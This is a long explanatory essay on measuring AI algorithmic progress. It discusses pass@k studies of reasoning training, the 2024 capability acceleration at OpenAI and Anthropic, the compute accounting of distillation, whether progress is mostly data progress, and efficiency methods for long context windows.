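The argument over whether instruction tuning creates abilities or draws them out has a sharper version here, because a researcher can let the base model try a problem hundreds of times. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

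pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models with reasoning training did much better than their base models when given one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

To see how this can happen, suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero, because the model has stopped trying the unusual approach that occasionally worked. With one attempt per problem, the average rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance on the second, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

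One reply is that many of the base model's successes are luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that tries hundreds of times may reach the right one through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution to most of them. Wen and colleagues (2025) checked more systematically, using another model to judge the reasoning and counting an attempt only if both the answer and the steps were right. On this measure, the trained model they studied did better than its base model on AIME at every number of attempts.

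The other reply is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. The improvement was largest where the base model had been weakest. On some maths problems the base model already handled well, the trained model still fell behind it when both had many attempts, as in the earlier study.

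Both sides are probably right about the models they tested. Short training on familiar maths mostly makes existing skills more reliable, and longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add new ones. OpenAI and Anthropic now train for far longer than any of these academic experiments, so the short-training result is a poor guide to their models. Whether training adds new skills matters less for compute accounting. A user with one question can't pick the right answer out of 256 without a way to check it, so a model that gets it right on the first attempt is very useful even if it has learned nothing new.

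### A break in the trend

Models began to improve faster in 2024, about when developers adopted reasoning training. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. If ten times more compute raises the score by about 9 points, a gain of 15 points a year is equivalent to multiplying training compute by nearly 50 every year under the old methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI notes that progress on this measure also sped up, by 40% from October 2024.

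The April 2024 date comes from fitting two connected lines. It is five months before o1-preview, so reasoning training can't have caused a change on that exact date. But if scores jumped in September, connected lines would have to bend earlier to reach the new level. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and ordinary models, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then a trend two to three times as steep. On the ECI, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and ordinary ones by 6. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't prove there was a single break.

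The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on maths and programming, where programs can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML, tests unusual machine learning tasks and showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Reasoning models also combined several changes that arrived together, including more reinforcement learning and more inference compute.

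In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out, in a thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the break in 2024 was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar factor of about two. Each company's progress is therefore about twice as fast as before 2024, not four times as fast, as it would be if the whole field had accelerated twice. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations came from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic began later.

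Epoch AI's scores for individual models broadly fit this account. OpenAI's best score rose by less than 3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. It rose another 14 points by the release of o1 in December 2024, then about 14 points a year until April 2026. Anthropic's best score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

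The Anthropic figures depend heavily on the endpoints, however. Stopping at Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, lowers the recent rate from 22 to 16 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, interprets Anthropic's data as a substantial jump when Mythos, a larger family of models, arrived, plus a more moderate change in slope. Anthropic also released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its speedup. That model scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor from four months earlier. So nostalgebraist's explanation holds only if the scale of reasoning training mattered more than its introduction.

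The rival explanation is that AI itself sped up Anthropic's research. METR, which had access to internal evidence, found that Anthropic's benchmark progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's broader estimate of the speedup in capabilities was about 2-fold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accepts that other causes may have started the speedup but thinks AI assistance now sustains it. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI boosts their own work about 12-fold.

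Outsiders can't check the most important part of this case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement deserves some weight because METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist didn't. But AI assistance can't explain OpenAI's similar speedup in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak, so this explanation needs a second cause, whereas nostalgebraist's explains both speedups with one.

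OpenAI provides a partial test of METR's explanation, because its researchers also have strong coding agents. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's data count against the explanation. The number of tokens its researchers used for coding rose by about 900% after July 2026, but the number of experiments per researcher barely increased. OpenAI's pre-training loss did start to fall faster around March 2026, which *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes to two years of delayed research and unused compute finally reaching a large training run. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 161.7 in April 2026 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September, or roughly 11 points a year, with no sign yet of a second acceleration.

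## Distillation and better training data

In distillation, a stronger model (the teacher) provides the training signal for another (the student). A student can get much of the benefit of reasoning training without going through it, by learning from a teacher that has. Distillation can appear to reduce compute enormously, partly because the usual count leaves out the teacher's compute. It is also one of several ways to give a model better training data, and some researchers think better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress.

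### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the text shows a model which token came next but not how reasonable the alternatives were. A teacher model's predictions contain that information. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gives the example of an image classifier that is shown a BMW. The classifier might assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times higher than the one it assigns to "carrot". A student model that learns to copy these small probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

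The difficulty is that very small probabilities hardly affect the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften the predictions with a temperature T. A model first gives each option i a raw score z_i, and the temperature determines how the scores become probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ e^(z_j/T)

Suppose a teacher scores three ways to end "the cat sat on the": 4 for "mat", 3 for "sofa" and 0 for "moon". At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, they are 57%, 35% and 8%, so "moon" now has a noticeable effect on training. The student's loss is

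L = −T² × Σ p_i × ln q_i

where p_i is the teacher's probability and q_i the student's, both at temperature T. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments to the student by about T², and the factor in front cancels this. That matters when developers combine this loss with the ordinary one for predicting the correct answer, as they often do.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits indicated how much each image resembled a 3.

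### Learning from written text

In the other common form of distillation, the teacher generates text and the student learns to predict it like any other text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, traces this to work by Kim and Rush in 2016. The student no longer gets the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. But the developer needs only the teacher's text, so it can use a rival's chatbot as the teacher.

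Both methods usually train the student on text that it didn't write. When people later use the student, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, and it may have had little practice at recovering from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher grade each token. The grade at each position is

r = Σ s_i × ln(t_i / s_i)

where s_i is the student's probability for token i and t_i is the teacher's. If the two agree, the grade is zero. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 95% and 5%, the grade is −0.83. This is the negative of the KL divergence, the same measure that keeps a model close to its starting point in preference training.

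*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tested on-policy distillation on summarization, translation and arithmetic, with students 4 to 38 times smaller than their 3-billion-parameter teacher. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it before post-training. The student continues passages from the training text for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher grades the student's 16 most probable tokens at each position. Reasoning training typically gives one reward for a whole solution, whereas this method grades every token and doesn't need a program to check the answer. But it needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company selling access to a chatbot can withhold.

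### DistilBERT and the 3% figure

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, is the source of a widely repeated claim about how much compute distillation saves. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) distilled BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, into a student with 40% fewer parameters. The student scored 77.0 on GLUE, a set of language tasks, which is 97% of BERT's score of 79.5. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT needed 3% of BERT's compute, or thirty to forty times less.

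The 3% appears to come from comparing DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later and more heavily trained relative of BERT, rather than with BERT, its teacher. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. For comparison, they mention that RoBERTa took 1,024 chips for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours, which makes the ratio 2.9%. The paper doesn't give BERT's own compute.

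DistilBERT also started with parameters copied from half of BERT's layers. Starting from random parameters instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, more than the 3.0 points lost by removing the loss for matching BERT's probabilities. So a good part of the result came directly from the computation Google had already used to train BERT.

### Copying a reasoning model

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 are better evidence. The company fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples generated with R1, using only the text and no reinforcement learning. To see whether the smaller models could have learned to reason by themselves, it also applied reinforcement learning directly to one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, as reported in *DeepSeek-R1*.

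| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test and probably used much less compute. At 512 solutions per step, the reinforcement learning run generated more than 5 million solutions. The distilled model was trained on 800,000 examples, repeated two or three times. Epoch AI estimates that these examples were about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total, so fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. That is less than 0.1% of the compute used to pre-train R1's base model.

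Reinforcement learning was even less useful for some smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME because the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve in a later attempt, reaching 22.3%, but a distilled model of the same size scored 55.5%.

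However, the comparison leaves out the cost of making R1. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

To find out when distillation is worth its full cost, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used distillation for the whole of pre-training, with students matching the teacher's probabilities. A temperature of 1 worked best, unlike in the digit experiment, which used 20. The student's loss L_S followed a formula of the form

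L_S = L_T + g × (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N and D are the student's parameters and training tokens, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor g depends on L_T and on how L_T compares with the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T, so a small teacher trained for a long time is as good as a large one with the same loss.

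A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because its predictions are harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, the increase in g outweighs the decrease in L_T, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The best available teacher is therefore not always the best choice for a small student.

Leaving out a correction for small models, the total compute is

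C ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is the student's training, the second is running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if two conditions hold. The student's training budget must be below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have other uses.

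If a developer has to train a teacher to produce only one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a lower loss. Given enough data, ordinary training also matches distillation even when the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted. These results show that distillation mostly reuses compute rather than removing the need for it. They are for predicting web text, however, so they don't rule out a larger advantage in post-training, where a few billion tokens from a reasoning model can make a big difference.

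### Who pays for the teacher?

An invented example shows how much the accounting matters. Suppose a student trained with 2 × 10^22 FLOP performs as well as an ordinary model trained with 10^24 FLOP. If we count only the student's training, the compute-equivalent gain is

10^24 / (2 × 10^22) = 50

Now suppose the teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train. If this student has to bear the whole cost, the gain is

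10^24 / (2 × 10^22 + 10^25) ≈ 0.1

so distillation used ten times as much compute as ordinary training. If the developer uses the same teacher for 100 students of this kind, each one's share is 10^23 FLOP, and the gain is

10^24 / (2 × 10^22 + 10^23) ≈ 8

Distillation breaks even at about 10 students. As the number of students grows, the gain approaches 50 again.

That calculation still leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher. If both models follow the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between parameters and text, the teacher has about 22 times as many parameters as the student. Running it on all of the student's training text would take over seven times as much compute as training the student. The gain would then be only a factor of about 6, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher. Running the teacher takes much less compute if the student learns from it only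 during a short post-training stage.

A company that can already use the teacher saves nearly a factor of 50, before subtracting what it pays for access. For the field as a whole, the factor is between 0.1 and 50, depending on the number of students. Estimates of algorithmic progress that count only each model's own training compute include the full factor of 50, unless the researchers know which models are students and exclude them.

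### Why it helps followers more than leaders

Distillation usually requires a teacher model that already has the desired ability, and the developer of the best model has no stronger model to copy. Distillation therefore does more to help other developers catch up than to speed up progress at the frontier.

The distinction isn't absolute, because a model can help train a better one if something improves its outputs first. When DeepSeek made R1, for example, it had an intermediate version generate solutions, discarded the poor ones and trained on the rest. A developer can also let a model think for a long time and then train it to reach the same answers more quickly. In both cases, the student learns from something better than the teacher's typical answer, though the extra attempts or thinking take compute. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers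 without any such selection.

A leading developer can also distil a large, expensive model that it never releases into a small, capable student model that it sells. Because customers see only the student, the newest products look more efficient than the research behind them.

### The limits of imitation

Before reasoning models, researchers had good reason to doubt that training a weak model on a chatbot's answers could make it strong. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) studied open models trained on the outputs of systems such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the models' style and instruction following. It did little for their factual accuracy, programming or problem solving, but people hired to compare the answers often failed to notice these shortcomings. They concluded that a company with a stronger base model could keep its advantage,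 though companies with equally good base models could easily copy each other's chatbot behaviour.

The results for R1's students contradict part of this, since their largest gains were in mathematics and programming. The most likely reason is that their training data included the working and not just short answers. A student learns very little from an answer such as "737", while a long solution shows how to break a problem down, check each step and start again after a mistake. The base models were also much better by 2025, and some were already specialized in mathematics.

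In a study that gave models many attempts at each problem, Yue and colleagues found that distillation did more than reinforcement learning, which mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved problems that its base model did not, even when both had many attempts, which suggests that it learned new ways of reasoning from R1.

The older finding about facts has held up better. R1's smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%. But on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, which require more knowledge, it scored 33.8% and GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's "mini" models are similarly weak at recalling facts. A small model can learn how to approach a problem from a few billion tokens, but those tokens can't contain all of the teacher's knowledge, and the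 model may be too small to store it.

### Distillation between rival companies

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can use distillation to make up the difference. Anthropic, for instance, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The essay concludes that distillation probably narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

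The evidence that distillation reduces training compute several-fold is weak. Judging by the models distilled from R1, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Gains that differ so much between two benchmarks are poor evidence about general ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so distillation saved at most a factor of six. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although the smaller model may have had several times fewer parameters. However, that saving is in size rather than training compute, and people comparing answers can overlook the weaknesses that Gudibande and colleagues found.

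By April 2026, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. It alleged that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert suggested, the total would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, and Epoch AI agreed.

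A rival can distill a model without access to its probabilities. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning of R1's students on text from R1, the same kind of output a chatbot's customers receive. A note in the essay says, contrary to the paper, that the students had access to R1's probabilities.

Chinese companies probably don't owe most of their progress to copying. Lambert argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings, so a company still has to build the practice environments and pay for the training. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy the results. And the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a model.

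Some people have tried to detect whether one model was trained on another's outputs by looking for words and phrases that particular models overuse. Such evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give it. Some have also suggested that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's outputs. Similar wording is weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because models can also pick up the same phrases from the large amount of AI-written text on the web.

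The overall gap between open and closed models fits the view that distillation helps but doesn't replace compute. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the earlier rough conversion of 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, 8 points corresponds to about 8 times as much compute. A developer with a tenth of the compute and no special advantage in efficiency would be expected to trail by a similar amount, though both numbers are approximate and some open-weight developers have more compute than that.

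### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Besides training on text from a stronger model, developers improve their data by filtering web pages, paying experts to write examples, and building tasks for reinforcement learning. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that these efforts account for a large part of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms, and that forecasts should treat data as a third factor alongside compute and algorithms.

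Millidge's main example is Qwen3, an Alibaba model from 2025. In his view, its architecture and training setup are practically identical to those of Llama 2 from 2023, but it performs vastly better. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's also included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge argues that this data prepared Qwen3 for the kinds of tasks on which models are tested. Llama 2 is probably better on untested material, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

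He also points to how much developers spend on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-made training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI developers as far as he could tell. Companies pay doctors and scientists to write questions with worked answers, and build copies of websites such as Airbnb where models can practise using a computer. This spending shows that developers value data highly, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves them.

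Millidge admits that he is relying on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. He suggests training both an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. He strongly expects the data to be the main source.

Patel and Han later ran a very similar experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They found a 12-fold gain from datasets and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes, so data accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2019 dataset contained around 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset came from a scrape of the wider web, which its creators filtered with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

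This supports Millidge, but only for small models and one kind of test. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a collection with many scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer programs, scored lower on them than models trained on the 2019 dataset, but might well have scored higher on a programming test. "Better data" here means data better suited to the test, which is also how Millidge uses the phrase. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore be closer to preparation for these tests than to a general improvement.

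The gain from filtering may also shrink in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little spare capacity for bad text, whereas a large one can absorb much more of it without harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it many times, which works less well than training on a larger, slightly worse dataset. On the other hand, the experiment left out synthetic text and expert-written examples, which are central to Millidge's argument. The contribution of data at the frontier could therefore be higher or lower than two-thirds.

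In his breakdown of nanochat's savings over GPT-2, Byrnes attributes a similar factor, 8, to better data. Nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages, which should help a lot with the reasoning and knowledge tasks on which it had to match GPT-2. But Byrnes was guessing, so his figure adds little to the evidence from the experiment.

Better data is a much weaker explanation for the older estimates. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and as Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, training data aimed at particular skills should improve that only slightly. So the better data Millidge describes can explain much of the progress on benchmarks, but little of the 8-month halving time for pre-training compute.

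In Epoch AI's essay, Ho accepts that most software progress may come from data and considers synthetic data and distillation the strongest part of the case. But he isn't sure their effect is large enough to account for this, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or distilled from others and still found very fast progress. Those studies could exclude only models known to have been trained in these ways, so undisclosed distillation may explain some of the progress they found.

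A commenter on Byrnes's essay made the more basic objection that synthetic data comes from algorithms, so a better way of generating it is arguably an algorithmic improvement. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and few people would describe that as progress in data. Similarly, a collection of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning becomes much more useful once someone has invented a training method that can use it. When data and a method are useful only together, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

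The distinction still matters for forecasting. Filtering can't keep yielding large gains forever, because most of the datasets Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages. Expert examples are expensive, and many help with only one kind of task. If data explains most of the recent progress, future progress depends heavily on whether synthetic text can replace these sources.

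### Distillation and falling prices

Byrnes also proposes that distillation is the main reason models of a given quality have become cheaper to run. That cost has fallen about threefold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that developers distil from them. Each new generation of small models can match an older, bigger and more expensive model.

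One commenter objected that inventing distillation should have lowered prices only once. The commenter argued that if a small model gets the same benefit from its teacher every year, the gap between the two stays the same and distillation adds nothing further. Byrnes replied with an example in which Alice distils an older version of Claude Opus into a model with 100 billion parameters, and Bob distils a newer version into one with 40 billion. Bob's model is smaller, but it has a better teacher, so the two models might perform equally well. Bob's would then need only 40% as much compute per token. The commenter accepted this.

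Distillation can keep lowering prices only while teacher models keep improving. If they improve because developers train them with more compute, that extra compute is the underlying reason that student models become cheaper, even though the saving would appear as algorithmic progress in a study of prices.

Nobody has measured how much of the price decline comes from distillation. Developers can also make models cheaper to run by training them on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, or by using a smaller part of the network for each token. To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher could train two small models of the same design on the same amount of text, one with a teacher and one without, and repeat the comparison each year with a better teacher.

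## Longer context

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, including both the prompt and what the model has written so far. In mid-2023, the standard version of GPT-4 had a window of about 8,000 tokens, enough for a long magazine article. Leading models now have windows of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. This change barely affects estimates of algorithmic progress, because most of the methods that made longer windows possible save memory or computation when a model is running, and most benchmarks use short prompts.

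### Why long context is expensive

In each layer of a transformer, attention turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the model compares its query with the keys of all the earlier tokens, then mixes their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The 1,000th token needs about 1,000 comparisons per head and the 2,000th needs about 2,000, so a text of L tokens needs about L²/2 per head, and doubling its length quadruples that number.

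Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads, with 128 numbers in each query, key and value. For every earlier token, comparing and mixing take about

4 × 80 × 64 × 128 ≈ 2.6 million FLOP

The rest of the model takes 2 FLOP per parameter, or 140 billion FLOP per token, at any context length. Attention adds only 2% to this after 1,000 tokens, but it takes as much compute as the rest of the model after about 53,000 tokens and 19 times as much after a million. The usual rule for training compute, C ≈ 6 × N × D, leaves attention out. For this model, actual training compute is about 8% above the rule's estimate if the training texts are 8,192 tokens long, and more than twice the estimate if they are 131,072 tokens long.

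The second cost is memory. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens at every step, the model stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 MB. A text of 131,072 tokens then takes about 43 GB, more than half the memory of an Nvidia H100 chip, for a single conversation. If each of the 64 heads had its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large, or 344 GB. The chip also has to read the cache again for each new token, so it can spend most of its time waiting for data.

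### Making it cheaper

The main methods reduce different costs.

| Method | What it changes | Main saving |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key-value heads | Several heads use the same keys and values | Memory |
| Compressed keys and values | The cache holds a short code in place of full keys and values | Memory |
| FlashAttention | The order in which a chip does the same arithmetic | Hardware use |
| YaRN | How the model represents positions | Training on long texts |
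| Sparse attention | Each token attends to only some earlier tokens | Arithmetic |
| Merging tokens in the cache | One entry stands for several tokens | Memory and arithmetic |

The first approach was to share keys and values among attention heads. In multi-query attention, proposed in 2019, all heads share one set, which made long windows practical but lowered quality. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, later designs recovered most of the lost quality while keeping the cache small. One of them, grouped-query attention, uses a few shared sets, like the 8 in the example above. Another, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed code that all heads share. Sharing saves almost no arithmetic, because every head still compares its own queries with all the earlier keys.

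FlashAttention doesn't reduce the arithmetic either, but it saves time by moving less data to and from memory. A simple program writes out the full table of comparisons, which for 131,072 tokens has 17 billion entries per head, and then reads it back. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. Byrnes reports that this made some training setups three times as fast. Like other hardware tuning, this counts as more compute, and the chip's peak speed limits the gains.

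YaRN adapts a model that uses rotary encoding to texts longer than those it trained on. Rotary encoding marks a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers, some quickly and some slowly, through an angle that grows with the position. If a model has trained only on texts of 4,096 tokens, position 30,000 produces angles outside its training, and its predictions become unreliable. Dividing every position by 8 would fit 32,768 tokens into the familiar range, but it would also blur the order of neighbouring tokens. YaRN therefore rescales mainly the slow rotations, which track long distances, and leaves the fast ones alone. The model then needs only a short period of training on long texts. For the 70-billion-parameter model, using 131,072-token texts throughout pre-training would take about twice as much compute as using 8,192-token texts for the first 95% of tokens and 131,072-token texts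 for the rest.

The largest recent reductions in compute come from sparse attention. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the indexer, that gives every earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 131,072-token text, the main attention makes 64 times fewer comparisons, but on a prompt of under 2,048 tokens there is no reduction. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate full attention, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. It found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous version, and the new model scored four points higher on one independent test of long-context reasoning. The extra training may have helped, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse attention.

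The indexer still scores every pair of tokens. Each score takes little compute, but *IndexCache* (2026) notes that in long texts the scoring becomes a significant part of attention's total compute. DeepSeek-V3.2 also still has to store an entry for every token, since the indexer might select any of them among the next 2,048.

DeepSeek's next models therefore shrank the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that merge several neighbouring tokens into one entry but keep the most recent tokens separate. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of DeepSeek-V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache. The V4-Pro cache is about 2% of the size it would be with the worked example's eight ordinary key-value heads of size 128. Moonshot's Kimi K3 instead replaces some of its attention with linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size. *From BERT to Frontier Agents*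 (2026) reports that Moonshot chose this design for efficiency on long tasks.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) saves more memory by sharing cache entries between layers and storing each number in the main cache in only about 4 bits. These savings multiply with the earlier ones, reducing the part of the cache that grows with the text to 890 bytes per token. A million tokens take 0.9 GB, compared with 328 GB in the worked example. DeepSeek's first model, from late 2023, needed 437 times as much per token, so the requirement has fallen by roughly a factor of 9 a year. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million now increases the computation needed to write each token by only a quarter. DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so an ordinary FLOP count would give a somewhat different figure.

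### The growth of context windows

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10- to 50-fold. The data end in June 2025, and most of the growth came early. Claude 2 offered 100,000 tokens in July 2023, and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 million in May 2024. Over the next year, only Meta's Llama 4 Scout offered a longer window, at 10 million tokens.

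The largest context windows then stopped growing. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* pointed out that GPT-5.2 had a smaller window than the older GPT-4.1 and that Google's largest had shrunk to a million tokens. It predicted little change in 2026, because the transformer limits window length and most tasks don't need longer windows. The prediction has held up fairly well for the largest windows. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1.05 million tokens. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year since Gemini 1.5 Pro, they would now hold about 10 billion tokens.

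Long windows have instead become common and cheaper. Anthropic's models had windows of 200,000 tokens for most of 2024 and 2025. The company's *Models overview* now lists a million tokens for all four current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs as little as $0.10 per million input tokens. In March 2026, Anthropic stopped charging extra for long prompts, as the software developer Simon Willison noted at the time. OpenAI still doubles GPT-6 Astra's input price for prompts over 272,000 tokens.

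### How much of the window models use well

A model that accepts a million tokens may still miss relevant information in them. Epoch AI estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%, averaged over two tests. In one, the model answers questions about the plot of a long story. In the other, MRCR, it must find a particular passage in a long conversation that also contains a similar one.

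| Model | Release | Window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 200,000 | 2,300 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with more reasoning | February 2025 | 200,000 | 11,200 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

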